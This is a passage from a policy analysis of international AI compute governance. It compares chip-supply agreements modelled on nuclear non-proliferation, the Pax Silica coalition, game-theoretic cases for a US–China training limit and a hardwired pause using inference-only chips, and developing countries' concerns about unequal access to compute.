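Belfield draws on the bargain that governments made over nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and also checks that nobody uses it for military purposes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the agency's inspectors. In return they can obtain reactors, fuel and know-how. Article III enforces the bargain by forbidding members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to these states unless the agency's safeguards apply. In Belfield's version, chips correspond to nuclear material and training runs to enrichment.

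Nuclear inspectors have an easier task, however, because they can measure uranium and work out whether any is missing. Tests can show whether an AI model helps people do things known to be dangerous, such as making a biological weapon, but a model that passes may still pose dangers that nobody thought to test for. Belfield concedes that scientists understand the risks of future models less well than those of current ones. He reasonably expects the tests to supply some of the missing evidence, but the agency would begin certifying states before it knew exactly how much assurance a certificate gave.

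The treaty also exempts from full inspection the five states it recognises as nuclear powers. A chip agreement that covered American data centres would therefore require Washington to accept more than the nuclear treaty does. The nuclear system took a long time to build. Governments settled the standard terms for inspections only in the early 1970s, well over a decade after founding the agency.

*Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal by the American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, is named after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech proposing an atomic energy agency. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely, and act together to prevent non-members from undercutting them. Control over chips mainly serves the third commitment. Belfield's agency would also share benefits, but its main inducement is permission to import chips. That permission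 is worth little to states that cannot afford a large data centre, and O'Keefe's promise of shared benefits is aimed partly at them.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want a "pause button" that would stop all training above a threshold, at least for a time. They compare it to income tax, where legislators set the rate, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors later look for evasion. Governments would similarly set a limit on training, locked chips and licences would block most violations in advance, and inspectors would look for the rest. Governments might also cap the number of chips that factories make, a measure that is not among Belfield's four phases.

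The thresholds cited as common in regulatory proposals are 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster. The training threshold is half of what GPT-4 took. The cluster threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at their peak speed for 16-bit numbers. At the sustained speed used earlier, those chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about three days. A pause set at these thresholds would affect many companies besides the leaders.

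A pause on training frontier models also removes the reward that Belfield's supplier states offer for following the rules, which is chips to train those models. Members must therefore think the danger is serious enough to stop, or be content with the models they have. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not yet exist.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched its own club, Pax Silica, in December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, leads the coalition, which focuses on AI supply chains. Some observers expected its members to enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), but the State Department described a broader effort, focused more on AI than on semiconductors. It covers everything from minerals and energy to data centres and AI models.

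Seven countries signed Pax Silica at the start, according to ITIF, a Washington technology institute, in its timeline *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Atlantic Council counts eleven, which may include governments that attended without signing. Norway became the fifteenth signatory on 6 May 2026, according to a US statement reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror as *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026).

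The largest expansion came at a summit in Washington in late June. Helberg announced that the European Commission, the Netherlands and Germany had joined, and that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would sign that week, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). He put the total at 24 in an interview for IANS's *AI security* (2026). ITIF gives 25 for August, and The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* gives 26 for November. Estonia took observer status.

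The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the members' founding text, is short and general. Members will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology, and they recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies on sensitive technologies. They do not agree to refuse chips to anyone, and they set no rules for training or testing models.

The declaration is also not legally binding. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* reports that the European Commission assured EU governments of this before signing, and told them the EU would keep its own export controls and investment screening. The Commission also planned to ask Washington to confirm that Europe would get advanced chips without export restrictions. One of the largest new members therefore wanted unconditional supply, the opposite of what Belfield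 proposes.

At the June summit, 35 countries also endorsed a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They aim for "a pro-growth regulatory environment", wider access to compute, and progress in both open and closed models. Members of Belfield's proposed club would receive chips in return for regulating developers, whereas these 35 countries have expressed a preference for light regulation. Their supply of chips does not formally depend on that either.

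Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces in full. The signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. The official text calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), the US government's term since Trump ordered the change.

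The signatories agree on what they want to protect. One category is sensitive technology that would give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage, or that could endanger members' security if someone misused it. The other is critical infrastructure such as ports, networks and energy systems. They call its protection "a shared endeavor" and plan five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
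- the adoption of SI in key sectors
- cooperation across the SI supply chain
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- SI security and resilience

Pax Silica does not make access to chips conditional on safety rules. Its clause on misuse and its working group on security could give members a place to discuss such rules, but the members have not committed to any. The Atlantic Council suggests that the coalition could become a common regulatory zone for AI. Its argument is mainly commercial, since common standards would make American products easier to sell in other members' markets.

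Some of the supplier states on which Belfield's plan relies had also not signed everything by 15 November:

| Supplier | Main contribution | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration on 15 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design and design software | Signed | Signed |
| Japan | Wafers and wafer equipment | Signed | Signed |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Signed | Signed |
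| Netherlands | EUV machines | Signed in June 2026 | Not signed |
| Germany | Lasers and mirrors for EUV machines | Signed in June 2026 | Not signed |
| Taiwan | Fabrication and packaging | Endorsed but not signed | Not signed |

Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the second declaration a week later, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign declaration on AI supply chain security*. Taiwan supports the first declaration through a separate joint statement with the United States, as Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* explains. What these governments have signed does not establish whether they would all act together in a dispute.

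Within Pax Silica, a buyer of chips, the United Arab Emirates, came closest to Belfield's scheme. At the June summit it proposed a platform that would show where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The platform would rely on continuous cryptographic tracking instead of periodic audits and build on a system from the Emirati company G42, according to MENA Startup Digest's *UAE, Qatar, and Bahrain Sign Key US-Led Pact*. This resembles the nuclear bargain on a small scale, since a state offers to let others check its chips in the hope of getting more of them. However, the checks would not require developers to test their models.

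### Poorer states, minerals and American dominance

Belfield expects his agreement to draw a long-standing criticism of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly divides the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not. He replies that American export controls already affect the whole world market, and that his scheme would at least show an excluded state how to join. This is a fair answer to a rich buyer such as Saudi Arabia, but a poor state that could not pay for the chips or staff a regulator would gain little from it.

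The Atlantic Council observes that Pax Silica's members, by contrast, seem to have been chosen for what they contribute, such as energy and capital from Qatar and the Emirates, and minerals from Australia. A poor country with none of these has no obvious way to join. Helberg defends the coalition as "a two-way street" whose members help to set its priorities, and he told IANS about practical projects such as $50 million in American aid for an AI logistics platform in Panama.

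Membership does not determine who benefits within a poorer country. The Philippines, which has signed the declaration, plans a 1,620-hectare industrial hub north of Manila as the coalition's first site. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reports that opponents fear the hub will damage the environment and displace farming and fishing communities. Thunberg, the Swedish climate campaigner, said that land and minerals should serve people and the planet, not "the wars and ambitions of imperialist powers".

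The coalition also depends on minerals from outside it. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in The Standard. The Atlantic Council judged in early 2026 that Australia and India could not meet the members' needs on their own. Norway, Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan have since joined, so defenders of Pax Silica can partly answer this objection.

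China's hold on minerals is strongest in refining, so a new member with a mine does not help much if its ore still goes to China for processing. The Atlantic Council therefore wants a fund to build refineries in the countries that mine the minerals. That would reduce dependence on China and give poorer producers more than the price of their ore. New members may not be exclusive partners either, since Kazakhstan also belongs to China's rival AI organisation.

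France objected most loudly to American dominance. In the debate before the EU joined, it described Pax Silica as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026). The declaration contains no American demands, but critics worry that Europe will come to rely on American technology and export rules in return for membership in a group that Washington chairs, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*. The EU is also to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips under a separate trade agreement, which supports this concern.

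Supporters answer that Europe cannot make enough advanced chips by itself and will have more influence over the rules from inside. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands took this side and wanted the EU to deal with Washington as a bloc. Erez Askal, an Israeli official, made a similar case for the San Francisco Declaration, calling for "Collaborative Sovereignty", according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. ASML gives Europe bargaining power, but the Elcano Royal Institute's analysis *Pax Silica* is less hopeful because Europe has no coherent semiconductor policy for using it.

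The European Commission answered France's objection by saying that the declaration is not binding. Its non-binding status protects European autonomy for now, but leaves members with few rules to influence. If the coalition ever made the supply of chips conditional on safety, the Commission could no longer give that assurance, and France's objection would be much harder to answer.

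## The case for a US–China limit enforced through chip supply

A club of supplier states can set terms for most chip buyers, but it can't easily set them for the United States, and China would probably keep training large models outside the club. Some researchers therefore want the two leading AI powers to limit frontier training together, with chip supply as both the incentive to join and the means of enforcement.

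### The race as a game

Suppose each government either limits frontier training or races. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10, with the American score first. They cover everything a government cares about, including safety, wealth and power.

| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States limits | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| United States races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If China limits its training, the United States gets 6 by also limiting and 8 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by limiting and 3 by racing. The United States therefore does better by racing, whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both race and each gets 3, when each could have had 6 if both had limited their training.

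Chip supply can change China's choice if the supply depends on what China does. Suppose foreign chips and chipmaking tools are worth 3 points to China, and the United States is already limiting its own training.

| American policy on chips | China's score if it limits | China's score if it races | China's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection to the limit | 6 | 8 | Race |
| Cut supply if China races | 6 | 5 | Limit |
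| Restore lost supply if China limits | 9 | 8 | Limit |
| Withhold chips whatever China does | 3 | 5 | Race |

The threat and the promise both work, but Washington never has to carry out a threat that succeeds, while it does have to keep a promise. Keeping it puts more chips in China, which could use them to train AI models in secret.

The threat also has to be credible. A cutoff would cost American and allied firms sales and invite retaliation, so if China raced anyway, Washington would carry out the threat only if slowing China were worth more than those losses. Beijing can work this out too, so Fishman's third condition for a chokepoint, that a cutoff must hurt the target much more than the state imposing it, also matters here.

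Restraining China solves only half the problem, because the United States still gets 8 by racing against a China that limits. Washington needs to face a penalty too, perhaps a Chinese cut in rare earth supplies. Let *k* be the penalty that either side suffers if it races while the other limits, and *p* the probability that the other side limits. Compared with racing, limiting then gains *k* − 2 points if the other side limits and loses 2 if it races. It is the better choice when

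*p*(*k* − 2) > 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/*k*.

With a penalty of 3, each government must be more than two-thirds sure that the other will keep to the limit, but with a penalty of 5 it needs to be only 40 percent sure. Heavier penalties can make up for some distrust, but the governments will still race if both expect a race.

### Trade throttling and second place

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not agree to slow down if the deal puts it permanently in second place. The paper concludes that Washington must be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

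In this game, China could reject a joint limit that would lock it into second place. If the limit froze an American lead, China's score for limiting might fall from 6 to 4. A threat worth 3 points would then fail, because China would still get 5 by racing. Washington would need a threat worth more than 4 points, or it could keep the smaller threat and also promise to restore chip supplies, which would raise China's score for limiting to 7.

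Whether a limit freezes the US lead over China depends on how the two governments define the limit. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the US. If both countries stopped training on the same day, that gap would last as long as the agreement. If they instead agreed to stop at the same level of ability, China could continue until it reached that level.

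Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, sets a ceiling of this sort. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and resume it in 2040. Such a ceiling should be easier for Beijing to accept, but Washington would have to accept losing its lead.

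Throttling supply also works only if there is still trade to restrict. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China* cites Nvidia's chief executive as saying that the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from about 95 percent to effectively zero by October 2025. When Washington later cleared H200 sales, Beijing told companies to pause their orders. The United States can still threaten to cut off the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and the foreign parts that Chinese chip factories need. But China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution adds that American data centres rely on many Chinese components, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

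A promise may therefore give Washington more to bargain with. China's clearest request before the September 2026 summit was for looser export controls, and it had separately sought relief on high-bandwidth memory, according to Tech Trenches. The difficulty is supplying something China wants without helping it train frontier models.

### The hardwired pause

One answer is to sell chips that can run models but not train them. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley, explained it in an interview with Nautilus.

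Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. An inference-only chip can run a model with fixed weights but restricts the operations that training uses to adjust those weights. Manufacturers could also configure the chips to run only models that had met safety standards.

Some designs go further and build the weights of one approved model permanently into the circuit. Such chips exist, but few customers want a chip tied to a model that will soon be out of date. Fithian and Holliday, writing with the economist Barry Eichengreen in Mint, expect these chips to become more attractive if new frontier models stop appearing.

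*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and estimates that they would take one to four years to produce. It also warns that owners could probably turn some current inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, to training without much effort. Designers would have to make the new chips deliberately bad at training, and they would have to expect determined attempts to get round the restrictions.

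In the meantime, governments would register the old chips and check that nobody was training frontier models on them. As the new chips became plentiful, owners would phase out the old ones. Researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared work in "scientific preserves" under international control.

The plan depends on several assumptions:

- The United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other has paused. The researchers do not assume that the two trust each other.
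- Chipmaking stays concentrated enough for a few governments to control new supply.
- Inspectors can find the vast majority of existing chips.
- Frontier training continues to need huge numbers of chips for months at a time.

Supporters of the pause think it could last about ten years under these conditions, or longer if training efficiency improves slowly enough. Fithian thinks a handful of governments could greatly slow a superpower that refused to join, but that imposing a pause would be much harder than agreeing on one. The chip supply chain is therefore more useful for enforcing this agreement than for coercing a country into it.

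Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in Mint that governments may keep the agreement because they will face the same choice repeatedly. The invented scores can illustrate this, if they now stand for a single year. Continued restraint brings 6 points every year. Cheating brings 8 in the first year and, once the agreement collapses, 3 in each later year. If a government values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, it should keep the agreement when

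6/(1 − *d*) ≥ 8 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ 0.4.

A government that values next year at least 40 percent as much as this year should therefore keep to the limit. This reasoning assumes that a government that cheats can be punished later. If a year's secret lead gave it lasting dominance, the other government would have no later chance to punish it. The three also concede that American and Chinese leaders may lack the necessary patience.

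### Existing chips and secret training

A halt to new production would still leave companies with the chips they already own. *The Closing Window* (2026) finds that tracking new chips is much easier than tracking chips already sold, and that untracked stocks become more dangerous as developers learn to train with less computing power or across scattered sites. Fithian is more hopeful about a census of existing chips because they are expensive business assets and leave records of manufacture, sale and tax deductions. Those records would help least with smuggled chips, whose buyers have reason to falsify the paperwork, or with a state that was hiding its purchases.

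Anyone who cheated would need many chips, however. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, one of its leading models of 2026, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If the run took 100,000 chips five months, a secret programme with 10,000 of the same chips would need 50 months to repeat it, and the result would only match a model that already existed.

Better algorithms would shorten that time. If they halved the required computing power each year, a programme that waited three years could do the same run in a little over six months. A pause would probably slow research on algorithms, since fewer people could test ideas at scale, but wouldn't stop it.

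Ordinary growth in computing power creates a similar problem. If governments pause training but let companies keep installing training-capable chips, a country that breaks the pause will need less time to reach the old frontier with each year that passes, according to *Agreements Have a Clock*. In its model, both countries benefit from the pause, but each still has an incentive to advance in secret. The hardwired pause would remove much of the growth in training-capable chips, which is its main advantage over a plan that only audits how companies use their chips.

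A secret factory is a more remote danger. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that nobody could build a hidden plant for frontier AI chips today because such plants are too large and complex. It considers a worldwide halt to production feasible for the same reason export controls are. It also recommends tracking chipmaking equipment, which would become more important if less advanced factories could make enough chips to matter.

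Cheating becomes more attractive as the chance of detection falls. In the game, a country that races while its opponent holds back gains 2 points before any penalty. A penalty of 3 outweighs that gain if detection is certain, but with a 50 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is only 1.5, so cheating is still worthwhile. Governments would then need better inspections or a heavier penalty to deter it.

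Inference-only chips could also help a secret training programme a little. Developers now train models partly on the models' own attempts at problems, and producing those attempts is inference. The programme could produce them on inference-only chips and save its hidden training chips for adjusting the weights. Chips that ran only approved models would prevent this, so that restriction may matter as much as leaving out the operations needed for training.

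### What a pause would cost

People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep selling them. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reported that Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no "material slowdown" in AI companies' growth from a pause. But on the first trading day after Amodei and other executives called in September for slower development, Nvidia's shares fell 3 percent, AMD's 4 percent and Intel's 6 percent.

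Ten years without new frontier models would mean giving up far more than what those executives were asking for. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a ten-year pause could lead to many deaths that new models would have prevented, although existing models and the scientific preserves might still deliver some of the cures. Supporters of the pause have to believe that the danger from continued training outweighs this loss.

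Companies have also committed enormous sums to expansion. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate from The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that capacity could presumably run existing models. But its owners would lose money on any training chips they had to retire early, so they would have a strong incentive to lobby against the pause. Companies that already had frontier models would also gain something, because no newcomer could train a rival. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday warn that regulators would have to stop them from exploiting this monopoly.

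The end of a pause might be dangerous too. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused during an international agreement could produce very fast progress once the agreement ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that pauses for 12 months. Pausing at the start adds 0.028 to the paper's measure of accumulated risk during the wait and removes 0.201 later. A pause that begins after month 12.8 increases risk overall, because the developer holds a more dangerous model during the wait. These figures assume that the risk of each advance rises in proportion to its speed. If risk rises faster than that, rapid progress after the pause could add to the danger.

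A hardwired pause should leave fewer idle training chips for such a burst. Ending the pause would still require careful management, because factories making inference-only chips could presumably return to making training chips.

### Amodei's plan for a slower race

Amodei's essay of September 2026 did more than any academic paper to bring a slowdown into public debate, but it gives chip supply a different purpose. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needs time to keep up. He does not want to halt training. His plan has three steps:

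- Outside evaluators work permanently inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei still opposes chip sales to China and wants the United States to act against smuggling and keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV. He also supports controls on chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable and said that Washington should maintain export controls while it pursued coordination with Beijing.

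Goldstein and Salib would use trade to get an agreement, whereas Amodei would keep the controls whether or not China agreed. Amodei's approach is the last policy in the table of chip policies, and it gives China no reason to limit if chips are worth the same to it whether it limits or races. It could give China a reason if chips are worth much more to a country that races. If withholding chips lowered China's payoff by 3 points when it raced and by only half a point when it limited, China would get 5.5 by limiting and 5 by racing. But chips are also valuable for running finished models, so China would probably still lose a good deal without them even if it limited.

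The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* bases a related criticism on a model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up. That outcome ends when the follower comes to believe a catastrophe would do more harm than it had thought, but cutting the follower's chip supply does not end it. On this view, sharing evidence of danger with Beijing should do more to bring about a joint limit than tightening export controls.

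Amodei describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. He considers the higher ones unlikely. One level between the ban and the pause is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, modelled on SALT, the American–Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express replies that governments can use satellites to count missiles but not to measure how fast a model is improving. They might have to send inspectors inside the companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes this, with American and Chinese officials reading code and work records. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks in 1987, when they agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

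The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a Cold War manual for containing China, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). This fits Goldstein and Salib's view that China will refuse a slowdown designed to keep it behind, although it is one newspaper's response and not a negotiating position.

ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down without a deal. Chinese developers save time by copying methods that American developers have already proved, and without copying they would be about 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the American lead would shrink but probably survive. In the game, this raises the American score for limiting while China races, perhaps enough to make limiting worthwhile.

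Keeping the lead does not guarantee the world's safety, however. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that some rules that make the leading country's development safer can raise the total risk of catastrophe if the follower keeps racing. The strongest reason for a joint limit is that it would also slow the less careful developer.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have begun to discuss AI risks but have not agreed to limit training. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, American officials wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks, sharing information about threats, and Chinese companies that had allegedly trained models on the outputs of American models. After the summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid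 AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel. It could help each government learn about a dangerous event in the other country's laboratories, but it does not oblige either government to prevent one.

The November rule on data centres serving Chinese companies came out shortly before Trump left for Asia. It also required licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the rule as an attempt to strengthen weak controls without antagonising China too much. Washington did not present it as a penalty that China could escape by limiting its AI, so it was not the kind of throttling Goldstein and Salib propose.

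Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

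Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part of the hardwired pause. The American public may be more willing to slow AI than its government is. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. Trump, however, rejected a slowdown in September and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he means it, he would score an American victory in the race well above 8, and it would take a much heavier penalty to make him accept a limit.

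The Institute for Progress recommends a smaller next step, in which the two governments use their dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare methods of verification. Neither would have to promise a limit yet, but they could agree on one sooner if an accident or a major attack changed their minds.

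## The case for self-reliance and open models

Under every plan described so far, the United States decides who gets advanced chips, either alone or with a few partners. Governments subject to these decisions have concluded that they should depend less on the United States. China wants to make its own chips. Most other countries can't realistically do that, so they seek some computing power at home, more than one supplier, and open-weight models that nobody can take back.

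### China's objection to chip controls

The US Commerce Department released its rule on data centres serving Chinese companies on 16 November 2026, and China's commerce ministry responded the next day. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* quotes the ministry accusing Washington of stretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The ministry asked for talks and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

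The complaint about trade with other countries is the strongest part of this case. If a Chinese company rents chips from a Malaysian company in Malaysia, neither company is American, and Washington bases its claim to regulate the deal on the American technology in the chips. China's foreign ministry calls this "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Long-arm jurisdiction means applying one country's law to conduct in another.

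American policy also lends some support to the charge about national security. Washington's 25 percent levy on H200 sales does not make the chip less dangerous, and if the chip is not a serious danger, it is hard to see why security required a ban. The American answer is that the danger depends on how old a chip is when China gets it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested in November that China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A Chinese official could fairly reply that the policy is to keep China behind.

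However, China also uses export controls, so it seems to object more to being their target than to the practice itself. When the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China responded a month later with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both governments then shelved their measures under a truce.

The case for making chips at home rests mostly on what has happened to Chinese buyers. A Chinese cloud company that planned around Nvidia would have had to change its plans for the H800, the H20 and the H200 in turn, and Washington is now restricting the chips it could rent abroad. Beijing was partly responsible for the trouble with the H200, but a company can't plan a data centre around a supply that either government may stop within months. A Huawei chip may be slower, but Washington can't stop its sale in China by revoking an export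 licence. Huawei's factories still need foreign machines and parts, so even China is only partly self-reliant.

### What China offers other countries

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, given at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi (2026) urged governments to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others" in AI. He called for open source and sharing, and said AI should not be a solo performance by one country. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, AI application centres with six regional groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, but he did not promise any chips or computing time.

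The day before, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, had signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. By then there were 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO's stated aims, international cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, are about as general as those of Pax Silica.

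*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July discussion of WAICO among policy experts. Speakers pointed out that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. One suggestion was that China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. That seems right, because countries can already use downloaded models without any action by WAICO. But the supply of new models depends on Chinese companies, and participants noted that commercial pressure was already making those companies less open.

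### How compute is divided among countries

The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has about 15 percent. Tanner and colleagues take these figures from the first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts. The other 191 UN members share the remaining 10 percent unevenly, with an average of about 0.05 percent each.

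The panel's estimate leaves out smaller clusters and any kept secret, so China's true share could be higher. It may also overstate how much compute the rest of the world controls, because the American companies that own most AI compute have built some of their data centres abroad.

New investment is unlikely to even this out soon. The acting head of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, told a UN meeting in July that the world would spend close to $800 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and that two economies host most of the investment in AI and semiconductors. Poorer countries get only 10 percent of investment in such strategic sectors, half their share in other industries. A data centre needs reliable power, cooling water, fast connections, skilled staff and predictable rules on data in the same place, and investors go elsewhere if any of these is missing. The UN transcript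 *Bridging AI divides* records his remarks.

### The fear of being cut off

A government that rents access to foreign AI can lose it through a decision it had no part in. According to Tanner and colleagues, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

The November rule gave other governments a second reason to worry. It requires licences for chip exports to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, CNA reports. A Brazilian company therefore needs American permission to fill a data centre in São Paulo with these chips, while an American competitor in the same city does not. Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains only the day before the rule came out. Washington was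 targeting Chinese companies, but the rule also burdens local companies in all five countries.

A supplier with this power can influence the buyer without using it. For example, it could hint that licences would come faster if the government dropped a tax on American technology companies or cancelled a contract with Huawei. Algeria's telecommunications minister told the UN meeting that a country without its own computing capacity and skills ends up governing a technology it cannot shape, which he called dependency, not inclusion. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, adds in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that some of the foreign systems these countries depend on have been trained on the countries' own national data.

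### What the UN Global Dialogue said about compute

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers among them, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told them that a handful of companies and countries held the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems. He said private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. The UN's *Setting the Scene* records the speech.

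Guterres promised to recommend a Global Fund for AI that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. He had earlier put its size at $3 billion, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. Spent entirely on chips, that would buy the 100,000 H200s in the earlier example, which more than a hundred countries would have to share. Those countries could not keep up in training frontier models with these chips, but they could run thousands of copies of a large open model.

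Nepal and Bangladesh backed the fund, and Bangladesh also asked for cheaper computing power for the poorest countries. Third World Network reports that two civil society coalitions wanted a "global facility for public compute", a network of research centres open to researchers from developing countries. A small version already exists in an academic network backed by the Swiss government, which gave African researchers time on Swiss supercomputers to build weather forecasts for farmers.

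Lesotho's deputy minister said data was a bigger barrier than chips, because public records are fragmented and unstructured. The deputy minister expected computing power to arrive once there was demand for it. This view is probably right for a country that wants a few useful services, but less so for one that wants to develop its own models.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs' summary listed computing power among the persistent divides and called for sustained investment. The Dialogue cannot force anyone to provide that investment. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says the process cannot bind the United States or China, and that groups of countries pooling their computing resources are more promising.

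In the consultations before the meeting, governments ranked building capacity first among their priorities, while most other groups put safety first. If governments want computing power that badly, more of them might accept Belfield's bargain of chips in return for safety rules than the politics of Pax Silica suggest.

### Three programmes and their imports

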